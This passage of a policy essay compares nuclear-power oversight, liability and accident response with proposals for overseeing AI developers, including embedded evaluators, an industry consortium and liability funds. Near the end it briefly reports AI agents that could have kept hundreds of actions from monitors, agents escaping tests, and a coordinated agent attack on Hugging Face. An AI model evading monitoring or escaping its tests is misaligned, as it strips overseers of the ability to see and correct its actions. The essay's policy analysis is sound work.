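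It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every owner joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. During the same years the NRC tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at every plant, and several of the worst performers closed, which raised the average. Electricity markets changed too. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that reactors' operating performance improved by about 10 per cent when states deregulated electricity and a few companies bought many of the plants.

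The absence of another meltdown is even weaker evidence that INPO helped. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. At the worldwide rate of about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about one in three. INPO probably did help, because its reviewers look for the bad habits that lead to shutdowns, but nobody knows how much.

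### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO's influence over the industry depends on every company belonging to it, but many new reactor companies have not joined. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit, because nobody yet knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors.

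This is partly because many of these companies still have only designs on paper. INPO had 11 suppliers in the programme and was talking to a dozen more. But none of the newcomers owned a reactor at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, told Camacho that they tend to see INPO as more red tape because they haven't experienced its benefits.

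Nieh has defended the NRC's plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed among owners who knew the NRC was watching, and it may not extend to companies that have never joined INPO.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether each developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

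Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as an outside evaluator. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly.

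This is close to what a resident inspector gets, except that Anthropic can withhold some design details from the evaluators. A reactor company can ask the NRC to keep a trade secret from the public, but it can't keep the reactor's design from the NRC. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although it says it generally tries to share design details when they really matter.

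METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows the uses and limits of such access. In a review separate from the new arrangement, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but publicly challenged the company's account by finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

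But readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He has a point, since a faster race would increase the risk METR was studying, but the argument also serves Anthropic's interest in keeping the details from its rivals.

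*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI company staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. The objection about authority is the most serious. The NRC's authority did not depend on the consent of the utilities it inspected, so Philadelphia Electric could not have told it to leave.

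OpenAI has given its evaluators less. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

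OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can explain publicly how these limits affect its conclusions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That last omission matters most, because checking a company's promises was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release.

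### An INPO for AI, and other proposals

David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, wants the big AI companies to build their own version of INPO. In the Los Angeles Times, he proposes a consortium that would start with a few large companies working in the United States and expand later. He sits on an INPO advisory board, so he knows the model well and has some attachment to it.

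The reviewers would come from the consortium rather than the company under review. Nuclear plants lend their best engineers to inspect one another, but Victor doubts that AI companies would do the same for competitors, so he would hire independent engineers at good salaries. His article doesn't specify how much they could see or whether they could halt anything. Their main job would be to learn about new risks and share what they learn, and he treats binding rules and penalties as a separate task. No such consortium was operating by December 2026.

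In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a different model, an AI standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An AI body with the same powers could choose its own inspectors, demand a company's records and put an offender out of business. Congress would have to pass a law granting those powers, and it has not done so. Without such a law, a company could resign from the body when it disliked a ruling.

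The White House accord of September 2026 has no such backing. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Each company can choose its own auditors or evaluators and negotiate what they see, and the accord does not oblige the company to stop if they find a danger. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way to keep its pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

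The chemical industry's experience shows how such promises can fail. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. At the time, the code had no outside inspectors and no real penalties, so a company could benefit from the code's reputation without following it.

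Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. A company can drop a pledge when an audit becomes awkward, but not a legal duty. Still, an auditor who can only write a report depends on someone else to act on it, and companies can easily avoid a badly drafted duty. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before they use automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders usually couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking it.

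### Do AI companies meet INPO's conditions?

INPO worked with a few dozen owners who shared a reputation, had little reason to keep safety lessons from one another, and answered to a strong regulator and a common insurer. AI developers clearly meet the first condition, since a handful of companies build most frontier models. But Chinese developers would probably not join an American equivalent of INPO, and companies that publish their models' weights might not either.

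The case that AI companies share a reputation is mixed. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath argues in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that one disaster could tarnish every AI company. That seems likely for a very large disaster. After a smaller one, a company might benefit from a rival's embarrassment because customers could switch to it, whereas a Philadelphia household in 1987 couldn't switch electricity companies.

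Commercial secrets are the biggest difference between self-policing in nuclear power and in AI. When INPO was founded, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a utility in Pennsylvania lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to prevent a shutdown. AI companies compete for the same customers, and the information an evaluator most needs may also be what a competitor would most like to steal, as Anthropic's redactions clearly illustrate.

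After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the offshore oil industry create a safety body like INPO, the nuclear industry's self-policing organization, but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology. It also advised keeping the new body away from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the industry set it up inside the institute.

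Companies can share safety information even when they compete. INPO survived the deregulation of the 1990s, when many reactor owners began selling electricity in competitive markets. In addition, much of the knowledge that keeps AI safe is not a source of profit. AI companies could tell one another how criminals got past a safeguard, or how an agent escaped from a test, without revealing how they train their models.

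The lack of a regulator may be harder to make up for. Victor argues in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that self-regulation has almost always succeeded because a government was ready to impose something worse, and he sees little sign of that in Washington. Outside Washington, the European Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market, and California sued OpenAI in November over what it called a loss of control of its systems. But neither can inspect an American AI company every day or close it as quickly as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. AI developers also have no jointly owned insurer that could raise a careless member's premiums.

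Without a strong regulator, an AI body should not copy INPO's secrecy. INPO can keep its grades private because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its own. If an AI consortium kept its grades private, the public might learn nothing, so METR's right to publish matters more than it would at a nuclear plant.

A consortium could still fix one weakness of the present arrangements fairly cheaply. Each company could pay a fixed share of the costs and give up the right to choose or dismiss its evaluators. The same evaluators could then compare several companies without worrying that a harsh report would end their access. But large companies might use the consortium to keep out smaller rivals or to agree on how fast to compete. Bhardwaj, who supports self-regulation, accepts this risk and wants the state to enforce the rules in the background.

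## Who pays when a rare disaster happens?

Inspectors sometimes miss a dangerous fault, as they did at Davis-Besse, so governments also have to decide who would pay for an accident. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents, but only up to a limit.

### Why insurers would not cover reactors

An insurer can price car accidents because it has records of millions of them and collects premiums from millions of drivers. Insurers lacked both for nuclear power in 1957. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress written for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), lists the obstacles to insuring nuclear plants: losses could be catastrophic, nobody could predict them credibly, and a small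 number of plants would bring in little premium income.

The insurance companies pooled their resources but could offer only $60 million of cover. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on their liability. Congress added $500 million of federal cover and limited total liability to $560 million per accident. Under that limit, victims of the $7 billion accident would have recovered 8 per cent of their losses.

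Later amendments moved the burden from the government to the industry. Under a 1975 change, the owner of every large reactor had to promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. When the 80th large reactor got its licence in 1982, these promises totalled $400 million. Private insurance had grown to $160 million by then, bringing the total to $560 million, so the federal cover for large reactors lapsed.

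Congress also made it easier for victims to claim compensation. Since 1966, victims of a severe release have had to prove only that the radioactive material caused their injury or loss and how much that harm is worth in money, not that anyone was careless. But this rule applies only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it did not do for Three Mile Island. Insurers still paid about $71 million over that accident, $29 million of it in expenses rather than compensation.

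### The pool today, and the bill for Fukushima

Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner in a shared pool owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if that isn't enough. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, including one at San Onofre that no longer runs.

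| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | – | $0.5 billion |
| Charge on every reactor | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The money would arrive slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that an owner pays at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full charge would take more than six years. The yearly limit protects financially weaker companies. Arceneaux and colleagues found that some owners might be unable to pay more than $50 million a year per reactor.

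The industry owes nothing beyond the $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to new reactors licensed up to the end of 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

Fukushima would have exhausted this pool. By March 2026 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation and off-site decontamination costs, and it expected the total to reach ¥13.8 trillion, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The expected total is $94 billion at about ¥147 to the dollar, the rate implied by the conversions in The Independent's *Japan says repayment of TEPCO Fukushima cleanup delayed*. That is nearly six times the American pool. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an accident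 involving three reactors at one site could raise the limit to $47.8 billion, which would still cover only about half of Fukushima's expected total.

Japan had no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company couldn't pay. The state advanced the money and is recovering it from TEPCO's special payments, future sales of TEPCO shares, and a levy of ¥195 billion a year on all Japanese nuclear operators. In effect, Japan set up a shared fund only after the accident. Japan's Board of Audit expects the state to need until 2050 at best, and perhaps until 2065, to recover the money. Taxpayers cover the interest on the state's borrowing, and the auditors estimate that interest at about ¥102 billion a year at current rates.

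### One defendant, without proof of fault

Most international nuclear law uses strict liability, under which the responsible company must pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 also place liability solely on the plant's operator, so victims cannot sue the company that made a faulty valve. The operator must carry insurance, governments may limit how much it owes, and the courts of only one country normally hear the claims.

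Channelling spares victims a long argument between contractors about whose mistake caused the accident. It also means a dozen suppliers don't each have to insure against the same disaster. But it gives suppliers less reason to be careful.

American law has a similar effect. Other companies can be legally liable, but the operator's insurance covers them too. A newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, links the American system with those of other countries. It would add only about $57 million to the compensation available after an accident in the United States.

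India tried a different rule in 2010, when its parliament, with the Bhopal disaster in mind, let operators recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor companies largely stayed away, and India dropped the provision in December 2025. Investors in American reactors also still worry about liability. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report, says that Japanese lenders held back from a reactor project in Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had promised that the lenders would not be liable for a meltdown, but had not put the promise in legal form.

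### Is the limit a subsidy?

Critics call the liability limit a hidden subsidy, because owners don't pay to insure the largest losses. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked their calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000.

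A rough calculation shows how widely such estimates can vary with the assumed accident rate. An accident as costly as Fukushima would leave about $78 billion uncovered. If it happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the average uncovered loss would be $780,000 a year per reactor. At once in 7,000 reactor-years, it would be $11 million. A large reactor generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy is between 0.01 and 0.14 cents per kilowatt-hour. A commercial insurer would charge more than the average loss because it would have to keep a huge sum available for an accident that might never happen.

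Supporters reply that the industry would not exist without the liability limit, and that victims get a guaranteed fund without having to bankrupt a utility in court. The guaranteed fund is a real advantage. The first claim is weaker, since Japan built more than 50 reactors under unlimited liability, though its suppliers were protected and its government helped pay compensation after an accident.

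The subsidy is clearer for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts don't join the owners' pool. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors might need no more than $74 million of insurance. The federal government would cover damage above that, up to $560 million. Beyond that amount, victims would again depend on Congress.

### Why coal plants rarely pay

Fossil-fuel plants get a much larger subsidy than nuclear plants without any special law, because nobody charges them for most of the harm they do. Coal's climate damage comes to 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour even at $14 per ton of carbon dioxide, the lowest official estimate from 2021. That is ten times the high estimate of nuclear power's subsidy, before counting deaths from smoke.

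Courts struggle with these deaths because a claimant normally has to show that the defendant "more likely than not" caused the harm. Suppose a plant's smoke raises deaths from heart disease in a region from 1,000 to 1,100 a year. The chance that it caused any particular death is 100 in 1,100, or 9 per cent, so all 1,100 families would lose in court even though the plant killed 100 people. A judge could award each family 9 per cent of its loss, but American courts have rarely done so.

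Strict liability wouldn't help, because victims would still have to prove causation, even though they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. People who developed cancer years after a reactor accident would have the same problem. A nuclear fund works best for evacuation costs and lost property, where the cause is obvious.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by charging companies according to their share of the pollution. In 2024 Vermont and New York passed laws that bill large fossil-fuel producers for part of the cost of adapting to climate change. The federal government sued both states the following year.

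### Proposals for AI developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI developer should be liable for misuse of its models, by analogy with nuclear law, under which an operator can be liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate. The paper also suggests federal certification of developers' safety practices and records, citing Price-Anderson as evidence that a liability limit can persuade companies to accept strict standards.

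They add that voluntary safety standards already matter in court. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radio receivers, even though most tugs lacked them. An AI company might likewise lose a lawsuit for skipping a sensible precaution that its competitors also skip. It is less clear whether obeying official rules would protect the company, and this is unsettled even in nuclear law. In May 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an appeals court ruling that lets people sue a nuclear company under state safety standards even if it followed federal ones, while three other appeals courts disagree, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

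Cristian Trout (2024) would copy more of the nuclear system. Under his proposal, frontier AI developers would be liable even if they weren't negligent, but only up to a cap. No one else would be liable, and developers would have to carry insurance. These rules would apply to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The cap is the least convincing part. Congress capped nuclear liability in 1957 because companies wouldn't build reactors otherwise, whereas AI companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without a cap.

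The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) wants courts to respond to near misses by awarding punitive damages, which are well above the harm actually done. If a developer's carelessness creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the average loss is $100 million. If the same carelessness has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, the court would have to award $10 billion for the near miss to make the developer bear the full risk.

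Such awards would need new law, since courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that these damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm. For a near miss that did $5 million of damage, they would usually be at most $45 million, far less than $10 billion. Huge penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses, which regulators most need to hear about.

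An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams goes further and suggests making executives and directors personally liable, with no insurance allowed. Japan's experience is discouraging. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* describes how a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13 trillion, and how a higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have foreseen the tsunami. No individual could have paid that amount. Personal liability might work better for a specific act, such as signing a false safety report.

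### What insurers and lawmakers have done

Many insurers are pulling back from AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI harms from ordinary business liability policies. They mainly fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. The risk of many losses at once also made reactors hard to insure.

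Some insurers sell specialist cover for smaller losses. Munich Re insures businesses against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and the start-up Armilla sells cover through Lloyd's of London for mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. There is little cover for AI developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower.

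The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a broader directive on defective products, which covers software, including AI, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law. Another bill, the RISE Act, would shield developers who publish information about their models from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals. Both bills date from 2025, and neither has become law.

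### Disasters too large to pay for

Liability deters a company only up to what the company can lose. Common Dreams puts Anthropic's expected valuation at nearly $2 trillion. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth that much that caused a similar pandemic could pay at most an eighth of the damage, and probably far less, because its shares would collapse. Its shareholders would lose only what they had invested. The threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrent to human extinction beyond the fear of dying, because nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

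This is the main reason the Common Dreams article calls for licences and independent tests before release, with insurance as an addition. Punitive damages for near misses partly solve this problem, because the company pays while it still can. But they don't help if the first serious failure is the catastrophe.

### Harm from copied and modified models

Channelling liability to the operator works for nuclear power because every reactor has one licensed operator at a known address. A model that customers use over the internet is similar because one company runs it, and that company's records may show who asked the model for what. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can modify the model, combine it with others and remove its safeguards. Investigators may never learn which version a criminal used.

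The European directive makes a company that substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer. That is fair to the original developer, but the modifier may be anonymous or penniless. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some victims may have nobody to claim compensation from. Kierans and colleagues' nuclear precedent fits stolen model weights well, since a developer should guard them much as a nuclear operator guards its uranium. It is harder to apply to weights published on purpose, because their release was not a security failure, so a law would have to make publication itself a ground for liability.

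A shared fund could pay victims without establishing whose model was responsible. British motor insurers do this through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers and charges the cost to the whole industry. An AI fund would still need proof that AI caused the harm, which would be difficult to get for an ordinary scam but easier for a large cyberattack that left copies of the agents behind.

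### What a shared fund would achieve

A shared fund gives companies a financial reason to watch one another. If ten developers each owed up to $10 billion after a disaster at any of them, each would want to know how the other nine protected their model weights and tested their agents. They could require every member of the fund to accept inspections, much as the reactor owners' property insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. The law would have to make joining the fund compulsory, or the most dangerous developers could stay out.

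Insurance can also put a price on risk, but Price-Anderson does this poorly because its pool charges the same $158 million for the safest reactor as for the least safe. Private insurance premiums are a better guide. The NRC puts the average at $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor. Ignoring expenses and smaller claims, an insurer charging that would break even if it paid the full amount about once every 450 years at each site. Engineers think severe accidents are far rarer than that, so the premium includes a large margin for uncertainty.

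AI insurers would know even less, so their first prices would be mostly guesses. In a second 2024 paper, Trout suggests that the government insure the largest risks and set each developer's fee by surveying experts, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The experts might still be wrong, but a developer that paid twice as much as its rival would have a reason to reduce its risks, and outsiders could ask why its fee was so high.

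An AI fund should also collect its money in advance. Reactor owners can promise to pay later because their plants keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere. AI companies depend much more on investors' confidence, and a disaster at one could leave the others unable to raise the money when victims need it.

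## What happens to an industry after an accident?

Besides compensating victims, a government must decide within days of an accident whether similar plants may keep running. Regulators can pause them, investigate, order changes at every plant with the same weakness, and then allow a restart or close the plants for good. Regulators made very different choices after the three best-known reactor accidents.

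### Three accidents and the changes that followed

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak.

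The NRC had most of the other reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for weeks or months while their owners changed equipment and retrained staff. It issued no new operating licences until February 1980 and required better instruments, training and emergency plans at every American plant. The undamaged reactor next to the melted one stayed closed until 1985. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science. However, utilities had begun cancelling reactors years before the accident.

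At Chernobyl in 1986, operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had let the reactor's power fall too low and switched off safety systems. In that type of reactor, steam bubbles in the cooling water speed up the chain reaction. The control rods' graphite tips also briefly sped it up as they entered the core. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

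After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers gave the other reactors of the same type redesigned control rods, extra neutron absorbers and more highly enriched fuel. Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors were all back in service by the end of 1987, and the last of them ran until 2000.

In 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of less than 6 metres. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. American regulators let the country's reactors continue running but ordered their owners to keep portable pumps and generators ready for a total loss of power, and later to strengthen some vents.

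### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have disasters however well people run them. These technologies are "interactively complex", meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also "tightly coupled", so one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. A nuclear reactor has both features, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled.

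Perrow thought the two features made conflicting demands on managers. Staff need freedom to improvise when a complex system surprises them, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. Extra safety devices might not help, because each adds complexity. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because he saw them as inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

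Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, kept spare equipment and people, and encouraged staff to admit mistakes. They also shifted authority as conditions changed. For example, a carrier normally runs on strict rank, but the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

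The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in an organisation that should have been highly reliable, and sided mostly with Perrow. La Porte answered that his group had never claimed such organisations could avoid accidents forever.

Both theories are hard to test. Perrow gave no accident rate, so a long safe period can't refute his, and the Berkeley group studied organisations that were doing well at the time. Three Mile Island is the accident that best fits Perrow's theory. Perrow later blamed disasters such as Chernobyl on leaders who had not tried very hard to prevent them. Better management could have prevented accidents of that kind, so the case for giving up nuclear power is weaker than he first claimed.

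The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was both complex and tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms, because hundreds of AI agents worked together in ways nobody had planned and faster than people could follow. But developers can loosen the coupling in AI systems more easily than engineers can in reactors. They can require human approval before agents act or cut off the agents' internet access, though this slows the agents somewhat.

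Perrow's warning about added safety devices also applies to AI, because the software that monitors agents can also have flaws. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Japan stops its reactors and restarts some

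Before the accident, Japan's 54 reactors produced about 30 per cent of its electricity. Their owners shut them one by one, many for routine inspections, and could not get agreement to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two reactors at Ohi ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then the country had no nuclear power until August 2015.

Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator's 2013 rules apply to old reactors as well as new ones. An owner must show that its plant can withstand stronger earthquakes and higher tsunamis, and must install more backup power and a separate control centre for use after a terrorist attack. By custom, the owner also needs the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town.

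The regulator has enforced these conditions. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to stop because its anti-terrorism facilities were behind schedule, and in 2024 the regulator refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because an active fault might run beneath it. Courts have intervened too. In 2016 a judge stopped a reactor at Takahama that had restarted only weeks earlier.

Owners have permanently closed 21 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident. Reactors at Onagawa and Shimane restarted in late 2024. In January 2026, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 became the fifteenth reactor to restart since the accident, and TEPCO's first. TEPCO shut it down within days because of a control-rod alarm and restarted it in February.

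### Deaths from dearer electricity

Japanese utilities replaced the lost nuclear power mainly with imported fossil fuels, which raised household electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, investigated whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. The researchers used such regional differences to separate the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster.

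Researchers studied monthly data from 21 large Japanese cities between 2007 and 2014. A 10 per cent rise in the price of electricity reduced household use by about 3 per cent two months later, after people had seen their bills. Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating, and the researchers found that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. The extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to make worse.

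Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. These cities had 28 per cent of Japan's population, and applying the same rate to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths.

The national figure is the less reliable of the two because it assumes that people elsewhere have the same climate and respond to prices in the same way. In the sample, temperatures were below freezing for 23 per cent of the year in the northern city of Sapporo, but for less than 1 per cent in most regions. The main finding held when the researchers left out the northern cities. In calculating the death toll, they also attributed the whole price rise to the nuclear shutdown, although oil was expensive in those years too, but they left out deaths from the extra air pollution.

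### Germany closes its reactors for good

In 2010, Germany's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Days after the Fukushima accident, it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors shut down. A few months later, parliament voted to close them all by the end of 2022. The government's reactor safety experts had not found a danger that required immediate closure, but an ethics commission had recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

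The main study of the costs is *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022). It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data from 2010 to 2019, to predict each German power plant's electricity output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. It then uses the model to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running, and compares that with what did happen.

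Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident for the closures to seem worthwhile.

A rough calculation supports them. TEPCO's expected bill is $94 billion, or about €80 billion. To save €3 billion a year on average, closing ten reactors would have to prevent one accident of that size every 27 years, or one per 270 reactor-years. The worldwide record is about one per 7,000 reactor-years if Fukushima is counted as a single accident.

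The number of deaths is less certain than the direction of the effect. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* takes its figure from a working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019). This version put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, well above the range published later, so 1,100 may be too high.

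Other estimates cover different periods and are based on different assumptions. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* gives 5,800 avoidable deaths in total and 230 million tons of greenhouse gases. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons.

One objection is that the closures sped up investment in wind and solar power, which helped make both cheaper worldwide. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the claim that the closures raised carbon emissions does not seem valid once this effect is included. Jarvis and colleagues allowed for faster growth of renewables within Germany, but not for lower prices elsewhere. The possible worldwide benefit is a better defence of the closures on climate than on health, because it did nothing for people already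 breathing the coal smoke.

Another objection is that the study assumes the reactors would have kept running. A 2002 law would have closed many of them during the same years if the government had not extended their lives in 2010.

The closures remained popular. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported them, and suggests that people find a nuclear accident easier to picture than deaths from smoke. Jarvis told Grist (*The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*) that the debate had treated air pollution as "a second order consideration at best".

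### Comparing the death tolls

| Cause | Estimated deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from Fukushima | 130 | Projected total |
| Evacuation around Fukushima | 1,232 | To March 2015 |
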